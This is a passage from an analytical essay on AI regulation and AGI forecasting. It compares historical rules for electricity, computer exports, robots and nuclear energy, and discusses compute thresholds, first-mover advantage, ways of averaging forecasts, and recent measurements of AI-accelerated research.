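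States couldn't regulate electricity sales across their borders. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not regulate the price at which a local utility sold electricity to one in Massachusetts. Only Congress could regulate such sales, and it had not yet done so, as Smith (2016) explained to a House subcommittee in *Federal Power Act*.

Congress acted eight years later, after a financial scandal. Investors had bought shares in holding companies, which controlled local utilities and often borrowed heavily. According to EBSCO's *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*, 53 of these companies, with $1.7 billion of securities, went into bankruptcy or receivership between 1929 and 1936. Insull's group collapsed in 1932. In August 1935 Congress restricted holding companies and gave a federal commission authority over wholesale electricity sales between states.

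### Computers

American companies have never needed a licence to build an ordinary computer or sell one in the United States. The Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, in 1951. Later federal laws dealt with particular abuses. The Privacy Act of 1974 limited what agencies could do with their records about people, after the Watergate scandal made secret government files a public concern. Congress first made breaking into certain computers a federal crime in 1984, a year after teenagers from Milwaukee hacked into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital.

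The government was much stricter about exports. A 1949 law already let it restrict the sale of strategic goods abroad, so it didn't need a new law for computers. By the 1990s, officials used a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide whether it needed an export licence.

US officials had to keep raising the speed limits in their controls on computer exports. In 1998 exporters had to notify the government before selling a machine faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to countries such as China and Russia. That threshold rose to 6,500 in January 2000. The threshold for needing a licence rose to 28,000 in August 2000, then to 85,000, and in January 2002 the President announced an increase to 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, counted seven revisions since 1993, which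 together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. At the pace Nordhaus measured, computing became only about 160 times cheaper over eight years, so officials loosened the controls faster than the technology improved.

Part of the reason is that they relied on the industry's forecasts. The President's report justified the 2002 increase by naming ten companies that would soon sell servers of about that speed. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May 2002. Commerce Department officials said they had not formally studied what foreign companies could supply because the industry had already made its case informally.

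Buyers could also get around the limit by linking slower machines. GAO concluded in 2000 that this had made the controls ineffective, and the State Department later took the same view. But a Defense Department analysis found that linked machines couldn't match a single powerful one. GAO also considered MTOPS an outdated measure of computer performance, and the government replaced it in 2006.

AI laws use similar thresholds, such as 10^25 FLOP of training compute in the EU and 10^26 in California. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they grow a thousandfold in less than five years. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers would therefore have to rise faster than the export limits did. If lawmakers don't raise it, it will cover more companies over time, many of them far behind the leaders.

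Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let capable models fall below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2024 would take only about 10^24 in late 2026. The EU's threshold would miss the newer model, and a higher threshold would miss even more models. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it responds, which a count of training compute leaves out. A threshold is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it is still an easy way to decide which models regulators should examine first.

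### Robots and driverless cars

Factories used industrial robots for almost two decades before one killed a person. In January 1979 a robot arm struck and killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan after he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. Another robot killed a maintenance worker, Kenji Urada, at a Kawasaki plant in Japan in 1981. Japan introduced binding rules on fencing and training in 1983. American manufacturers and safety engineers published a voluntary standard in 1986, while federal inspectors relied on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe. The usual safeguard was a fence with a gate that cut the robot's power when someone opened it.

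American states used permits to regulate driverless cars, because the cars can't be fenced off from people. Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars in 2011, at Google's urging, nine years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. California began issuing test permits in 2014 and required companies to report crashes.

State officials have suspended self-driving car programs within weeks of a serious crash, without needing a new law. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Arizona had no comparable permit system, but its governor suspended Uber's tests in March 2018, eight days after one of the company's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road.

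### Nuclear energy

Congress made nuclear materials and plants a government monopoly in August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and eight years before a reactor first supplied a power grid. International control was much harder to establish.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the American plan to a committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought inspections alone would fail, because a country could use the same materials for power stations or bombs. It therefore proposed that a UN agency own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have a large advantage if the agreement collapsed.

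Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He wanted no country to be able to veto the punishment of violators, and he wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union proposed that the United States destroy its bombs first, within three months of a treaty. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, ending any chance that it would take effect.

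Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced more obstacles than were needed to make it fail. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the two countries' stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Later agreements were less ambitious. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, four years after China became the fifth country to test a bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections, while the five that had them promised to negotiate disarmament.

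In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, though many countries also felt safe under American or Soviet protection. Even so, Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991.

### The delays, and two dates for AGI

The table counts from each technology's first commercial use. For nuclear energy, that was the first reactor to supply a grid, although people already knew from Hiroshima what the technology could do.

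| Technology | Rule | Delay | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (1882) | National Electrical Code, 1897 (voluntary) | 15 years | Fires |
| Electricity | State commissions, 1907 | 25 years | Disputes over prices and city control |
| Electricity | Federal law, 1935 | 53 years | A court ruling and bankruptcies |
| Computers (1951) | Export law, 1949 | 2 years before | The Cold War |
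| Computers | Privacy Act, 1974 | 23 years | Watergate |
| Computers | First federal computer-crime law, 1984 | 33 years | Break-ins by teenagers |
| Industrial robots (1961) | Japanese safety rules, 1983 | 22 years | Deaths of workers |
| Driverless taxis (2020) | Nevada's law, 2011 | 9 years before | Lobbying by Google |
| Nuclear power (1954) | US government monopoly, 1946 | 8 years before | Hiroshima |
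| Nuclear power | IAEA, 1957 | 3 years | The arms race and interest in reactors |
| Nuclear power | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 14 years | The spread of weapons |

If AGI arrives in five years, it will come about nine years after ChatGPT. Of the binding rules in the table that followed commercial use, only the IAEA's came that quickly. If AGI takes 25 years, it will come 29 years after ChatGPT, which is longer than most of the rules in the table took.

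The delays depend on which law we count. Massachusetts extended its gas board's authority to electric companies in 1887, and counting that law would cut the delay for state regulation from 25 years to five. The EU also moved quickly on AI, adopting its AI Act less than two years after ChatGPT's release. But the first law on a technology is often inadequate. Congress did not regulate electricity sales between states until 28 years after Wisconsin's law. A 28-year delay after the AI Act would last until 2052, too late even for the later AGI date.

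If AGI is five years away, governments will mostly have to use powers they already have or can create quickly. Driverless cars are the most useful precedent, because officials already required permits and could suspend them without waiting for a legislature. Having draft laws ready would also help. A senator introduced the bill that created the US government's nuclear monopoly four months after Hiroshima, and it became law within a year.

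If AGI is 25 years away, governments can learn more from accidents, as they did with electricity. They could start with voluntary standards, see which ones prevent harm and make those compulsory. This approach depends on early AI accidents being serious enough to get attention but small enough to recover from, which nobody can guarantee.

### Why some rules would transfer badly

Rules were easiest to enforce when inspectors had something physical to check, few companies supplied it, harm occurred close to its source, and the technology was expensive to copy.

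| Technology | What inspectors can check | Suppliers | Where harm appears | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Wiring, meters and accounts | Often one company per city | On the spot | Hard: needs another power station |
| Fast computers | Speed before sale, but often not later use | Few at first, then many | Abroad, often in secret | Buyers can link slower machines |
| Robots and driverless cars | The machine and its accidents | Many robot makers, few taxi operators | On the spot | Easy for software, hard for machines |
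| Nuclear energy | Fuel, plants and test explosions | Mostly governments | Obvious, and possibly worldwide | Easy for designs, hard for bomb fuel |
| AGI | Chips and buildings, but abilities only in part | Very few makers of the best chips, several leading developers | Anywhere, possibly after a delay | Easy for the program, which still needs chips |

The approach behind wiring rules would carry over to AI only for ordinary failures. Insurers could judge the risk of bad wiring because fires were common and they had records of claims. They could do the same for a chatbot that gives customers wrong information, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. The problem of regulating electricity sold across state lines would also come up sooner with AI, since a developer can serve users in every state from the day it releases a model.

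AI chips resemble bomb fuel in that only a few companies can make the best ones, so governments could track them from the factory. But uranium for a bomb has to be much more enriched than reactor fuel, and inspectors can measure the difference. The same AI chip can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, and counting chips doesn't show how they are being used. Export officials had this problem with computers too. In 2002, GAO found that the United States couldn't monitor how buyers in China used many of the machines it had sold them.

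A stolen model would also spread faster than a stolen bomb design. Soviet spies got detailed information about the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and processing plants. Someone who stole an AGI model would need only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer than it took to train it.

Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead AI and already earn a lot from it. The dangers of AI are also harder to see. Governments seriously considered giving a UN agency the world's uranium partly because they had just fought a terrible war and seen two cities destroyed. A proposal to give a UN agency the world's AI data centres would have much less support unless something comparable happened.

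### Does the first country to build AGI win?

The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed largely because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would risk giving the other an advantage. Governments would face a similar risk if they slowed or inspected AGI development, and the size of that risk depends on how much being first is worth.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses the history of electricity to argue that being first with a technology is worth less than people assume. Electricity changed armies and navies through many separate uses, including radio, searchlights and gun aiming, and made the factories that supplied them more productive. Most of these changes took decades. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains didn't want orders from shore.

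Russia used electronic countermeasures in combat as early as 1904 and had advanced electric mines, but it had few electrical engineers and depended on foreign suppliers. In 1914 the Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could follow their plans, and captured 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain had a much stronger electrical industry and far better military communications.

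Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the whole difference. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare the two countries' submarines, a narrower technology, and find that Russia was much closer to Britain. This supports their argument, but Russian submarines relied on German diesel-electric engines, which weakens the comparison. They also acknowledge that they have only one case. If AI follows electricity's timeline, they think its most important military effects could take until around the 2050s.

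Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, extends the argument to whole economies. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and new manufacturing methods across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, yet American firms made wider use of computers. Ding thinks the decisive factor was a large supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt a general-purpose technology to each industry. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz (2024) concludes from this that governments should invest in broad technical education instead of concentrating on the most advanced research.

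In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner says Ding's theory explains past winners but gives governments little help in recognising a general-purpose technology early. Ding replies that researchers can look for one by counting how many fields mention it in patents. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had only half as many people, while China has four times as many as the United States. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, a higher share than China's 65 percent today.

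Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If so, that would be a serious problem for Ding's theory, because a country whose AGI could adapt itself to each industry would no longer need a large supply of engineers.

People who think a lead in AGI could be decisive expect AGI to speed up AI research. Suppose one country is six months ahead and AGI makes its research four times as fast. By the time its rival has AGI, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace. The rival's research then speeds up too, so it may stay six months behind, but six months now represents much more progress. The leader could make its advantage permanent if it used those six months to disable the rival's data centres or develop weapons that the rival couldn't counter.

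Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this idea became popular among American officials after ChatGPT's release. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that lasting dominance is unlikely because it would require a breakthrough that rivals couldn't copy. A Lowy Institute article makes a similar point about China, whose developers are close behind American ones, and notes that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

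Nuclear weapons are good evidence that a technological lead can be hard to use. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and Secretary of State James Byrnes found that this didn't help him negotiate with the Soviet Union. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while nobody has identified a similar limit for AI.

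In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from his newsletter ChinAI, Ding still suggests that transformative AI may not affect national power for ten years or more. If so, American chip controls would have time to backfire, because they encourage China to build its own chip industry.

If Ding is right, a country could delay its most advanced models for a year without losing much, as long as its firms kept adopting existing ones. But if a short lead could be decisive, the same delay might let a rival win. The country's government would then have good reason to demand inspections of rivals before accepting any limits itself, much as Baruch did in 1946.

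## How should comparisons that disagree be weighed?

Ding and the people who think a short lead in AGI could be decisive disagree mainly about whether AI will behave like electricity. Fisher and Severini argue that most disputes over whether AGI will transform society are also about how AI compares with past technologies. The two sides may agree about current AI systems and still disagree about the history of technology. A forecaster therefore has to decide which comparisons deserve weight, and then how to combine answers that can differ a hundredfold.

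### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions by how long they keep raising productivity growth. Light bulbs helped people see their work and avoid accidents, so output per hour rose as workplaces installed them. Once almost every workplace had them, output per hour stayed higher but its growth fell back to the earlier rate. The dynamo, the paper's example of a general-purpose technology, set off one round of gains after another. The compound microscope made research itself more productive.

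These differences grow over time. If a light bulb raises output per hour by 10 percent over a decade, people fifty years later are still only 10 percent better off than they would have been without it. If a microscope raises yearly growth from 2 to 3 percent, they are 63 percent better off after fifty years, and the gap keeps widening.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool for making further discoveries, like the microscope. They find the case weakest on adoption, because in mid-2025 few firms outside large corporations used it and examples of large profits from it were rare. Their classification supports a forecast of large gains but doesn't show when those gains will arrive.

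A better research tool may not raise growth permanently, either. In the Jones model that Davidson used, a single improvement in research methods speeds up growth only for a while, because each further percentage gain in technology takes more work. Growth stays higher only if the tools keep improving. AI systems already help to build their successors, whereas microscopes did little to help people build better microscopes. Forecasters who think this difference is decisive use another reference class, which yields the most radical forecasts.

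### Earlier jumps in the world's growth rate

Robin Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. If a third transition were similar, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson took this pattern as weak evidence that a new era of growth could begin within a century.

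David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted a smooth curve instead of separate eras. In its simplest form,

growth rate = *a* × (size of the economy)^*b*

If *b* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite on a definite date:

years remaining = 1 / (*b* × current growth rate)

Roodman added random shocks to the model, fitted it to 12,000 years of estimated world output, and got a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite. He took this as a sign that steady growth is not the normal state of the world economy, which might speed up sharply or collapse, though he didn't believe output would actually become infinite.

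The curve already fits badly. With *b* at 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate, and world growth at 3 percent a year, the formula gives 67 years. A date of 2047 would have required growth of about 7 percent in 2020.

In another 2021 report, on whether AI could cause explosive growth (which he defined as more than 30 percent a year), Davidson offered an explanation for the slowdown. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI that could do research might restore it, because higher output would pay for more chips to run more artificial researchers.

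The explanation is plausible, but the class contains only two transitions, and the figures for ancient economies are mostly guesswork. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that these figures fit a few separate jumps about as well as a steady acceleration, which would leave no evidence in the record that another jump is due. Growth in the richest countries has also been fairly steady for 150 years, even as they adopted electricity and computers. Even with unlimited artificial researchers, slow physical steps such as construction and clinical trials could limit economic growth.

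Many forecasters who expect AGI don't expect explosive growth. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, about half of them "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median superforecaster gave a 75 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI exists, but less than a 3 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in any year by then. The experts' median on the growth question was 19 percent.

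Another drawback of using the growth class to date AGI is that it concerns economic transformation, and its modern version assumes that AI capable of research will cause that transformation. The class is therefore more informative about what might follow AGI than about when AGI will arrive, unless AI is already speeding up AI research.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI speeds up research by 5 percent, and the faster research improves AI by another 4 percent. If each further gain is also 0.4 times the one before it, the gains shrink and add up to about 17 percent (10 + 4 + 1.6 + …). Progress would keep accelerating by itself if each gain produced another at least as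 large. In September 2026 they roughly calculated that the feedback was below that threshold, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

Fast progress alone doesn't show that AI research has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that progress can be rapid below it, and that a system can cross it before anyone sees progress accelerate. Companies that learn from one another could also cross it together, even if none would cross it alone.

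The best measurement so far comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. METR's central estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9.

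METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. AI's contribution alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Most of this help came from researchers using AI as an assistant rather than from AI working alone. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

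Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to want a reputation for rapid progress, though METR reached its own conclusions. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR adds that the tasks are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, either of which could make the speed-up look larger than it is.

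Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied.

METR and Naam could both be right, because they measured different work. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become much better at improving benchmark scores without becoming much better at other valuable tasks. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but it is uncertain by how much, and nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself.

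The answer to that last question greatly affects the date. If AGI would take ten years at the old pace, it would take five at twice that pace, and two and a half if the pace then doubled again every year.

### What counts as an outside view

Forecasters often settle such arguments by appealing to "the outside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, objected to this in a 2021 essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he found people also using it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, and distrusting any conclusion that sounds strange. Good results with reference classes don't show that these other methods work. He proposed that forecasters drop the term and name the method they are using.

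His criticism applies to much of the debate about AGI. In the loose sense, Davidson's prior, a chart of chip prices and a survey of researchers are all outside views, but they fail for different reasons. A prior can start from the wrong reference class, a trend can break, and experts can share a mistake. Two outside views that agree may also rely on much of the same evidence, for example if the researchers surveyed have all seen the chart of chip prices.

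The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly complains that people say "outside view" to end a conversation. Others object that the method turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing classes that favour its own conclusion. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, replies that a base rate should start a conversation, and that some classes are clearly more plausible than others. He cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. Even such a dispute is informative if it shows which class a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate.

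Kokotajlo's point is compatible with this defence. A forecaster can begin from a base rate and still say exactly where it came from.

### Averaging the answers

A forecaster has to check that comparisons are about the same event before combining them. The history of electrification, for example, gives no probability of AGI by 2036.

Suppose three methods do address that question. Counting years of failure gives 3 percent, growth in compute gives 15 percent, and extrapolating time horizons gives 60 percent. (The numbers are illustrative.) Their ordinary average is 26 percent. Another rule is to convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds and take the cube root:

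(3/97 × 15/85 × 60/40)^(1/3) = 0.20

Odds of 0.20 to 1 equal a probability of 17 percent. Statisticians call this the geometric mean of odds.

The ordinary average is appropriate if the forecaster thinks one of the three methods is right and gives each a one-third chance. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are imperfect estimates of the same quantity, each likely to be too high or too low by some factor. A very low estimate pulls down the geometric mean much more than the ordinary average. If the lowest estimate were 0.03 percent instead of 3 percent, the ordinary average would fall only from 26 to 25 percent, while the geometric mean would fall from 17 to 4 percent, and to zero if any estimate were zero.

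The geometric mean and the ordinary average also handle new evidence differently. Suppose a discovery multiplies the odds from every method by five. The geometric mean becomes 50 percent, whether the forecaster averages before or after the update. The ordinary average becomes 64 percent if the forecaster averages first, but 49 percent if the forecaster updates each method first. This gap disappears if the forecaster also gives more weight to the methods that made the discovery seem likely.

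Counting similar comparisons separately can distort the result under either rule. If the forecaster adds a second extrapolation of capabilities, also at 60 percent, the ordinary average rises from 26 to 35 percent and the geometric mean from 17 to 25 percent. If both extrapolations rely on the same few AI models, they should together count as one comparison.

Freitas-Groff's estimates show how much the choice of rule can matter. He was forecasting how likely superhuman AI would be to cause human extinction within fifty years, not when AGI would arrive. This table shows the weighted averages he calculated within five of his reference classes.

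| Reference class | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Harm from current AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |

Across all his classes, the ordinary average is 3.75 percent, more than a hundred times the geometric mean of 0.032 percent for the same cases. Before taking geometric means, he replaced zeros with the next-lowest estimate. He calls the exercise rough, and one figure in the last row must be wrong, because the geometric mean there is higher than the highest estimate he lists for that class. That error can't explain the hundredfold gap, though, because it affects only one class.

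Choices within a reference class matter nearly as much. About half of large animal species died out soon after humans arrived. Humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no such extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average great ape species wiped out about 6 percent of large animal species. If he counts all 450 primate species instead, the average is 0.1 percent.

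For AGI dates, the ordinary average seems the better default, because forecasters are seriously unsure which class is right and shouldn't let one very confident low estimate outweigh the rest. But one high estimate can dominate the average, as in the example above, where the 60 percent estimate supplies 20 of the 26 points. Anyone who publishes a combined forecast should give the result under both rules.

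### From the base rate to current forecasts

Current forecasts of AGI differ by more than two decades, partly because they define it differently.

| Forecast | When made | What must exist | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | July 2026 | One system that passes a long Turing test, exams and coding tests, and can assemble a model car | 50% by October 2032 |
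| AI Impacts survey of researchers | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April to May 2026 | AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The panel's definition comes from *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be scored. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, so the panel's unconditional probability for 2050 is closer to 40 percent.

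The AI Futures forecast is the newest and changed the most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and METR's report was the largest reason for the change. The table instead uses their forecast for white-collar work, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, because white-collar work is closer to AGI. Mowshowitz puts the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

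Davidson's calendar-year rule provides a common starting point. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 70 years without AGI, the odds of AGI within the next *k* years are *k* to 369. The next table shows how many times more likely the evidence from AI itself must be if AGI arrives by the stated date than if it doesn't. The last column uses a higher first-trial probability of 1/100.

| Forecast | Base rate from 1/300 | Evidence needed from 1/300 | Evidence needed from 1/100 |
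|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures: 35 to 65% by the end of 2027 | 0.3% | 200 to 690 times | 90 to 310 times |
| Metaculus: 50% by 2032 | 1.6% | 62 times | 28 times |
| AI Impacts survey: 50% by 2042 | 4.2% | 23 times | 11 times |
| Expert panel: about 40% by 2050 | 6.1% | 10 times | 5 times |

Factors in the hundreds can be reasonable. A house is very unlikely to burn down on any given day, but someone who sees flames in the window should immediately conclude that it is on fire. The base rate is also too low for a period of very fast growth in compute. Davidson's compute version gives about 1.4 percent for such a year, which reduces the factor needed for the AI Futures forecast to between 38 and 130.

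METR's report alone can't provide that much evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given about a 4 percent chance to the kind of acceleration that METR found. Suppose this acceleration had an 80 percent chance of appearing if AGI arrives in 2027 and a 4 percent chance otherwise. The report would then multiply the odds of AGI in 2027 by 20, raising the probability from 0.3 percent to about 5 percent. If flaws in the benchmarks would have produced a similar result a third of the time anyway, the factor is only 2.4. Someone who now gives AGI in 2027 a 50 percent chance must therefore have already had other strong evidence, such as the growth of time horizons, and must trust that it applies to work beyond software.

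Recent checks of past forecasts give some reason to distrust the later dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. But the AI Futures team expected faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that measured progress was about 65 percent of the pace in the team's scenario, and a July 2026 update raised that to 75 percent.

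Scores like these are possible only when forecasters define their terms. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so the firm will have no agreed test when it grades the prediction next year.
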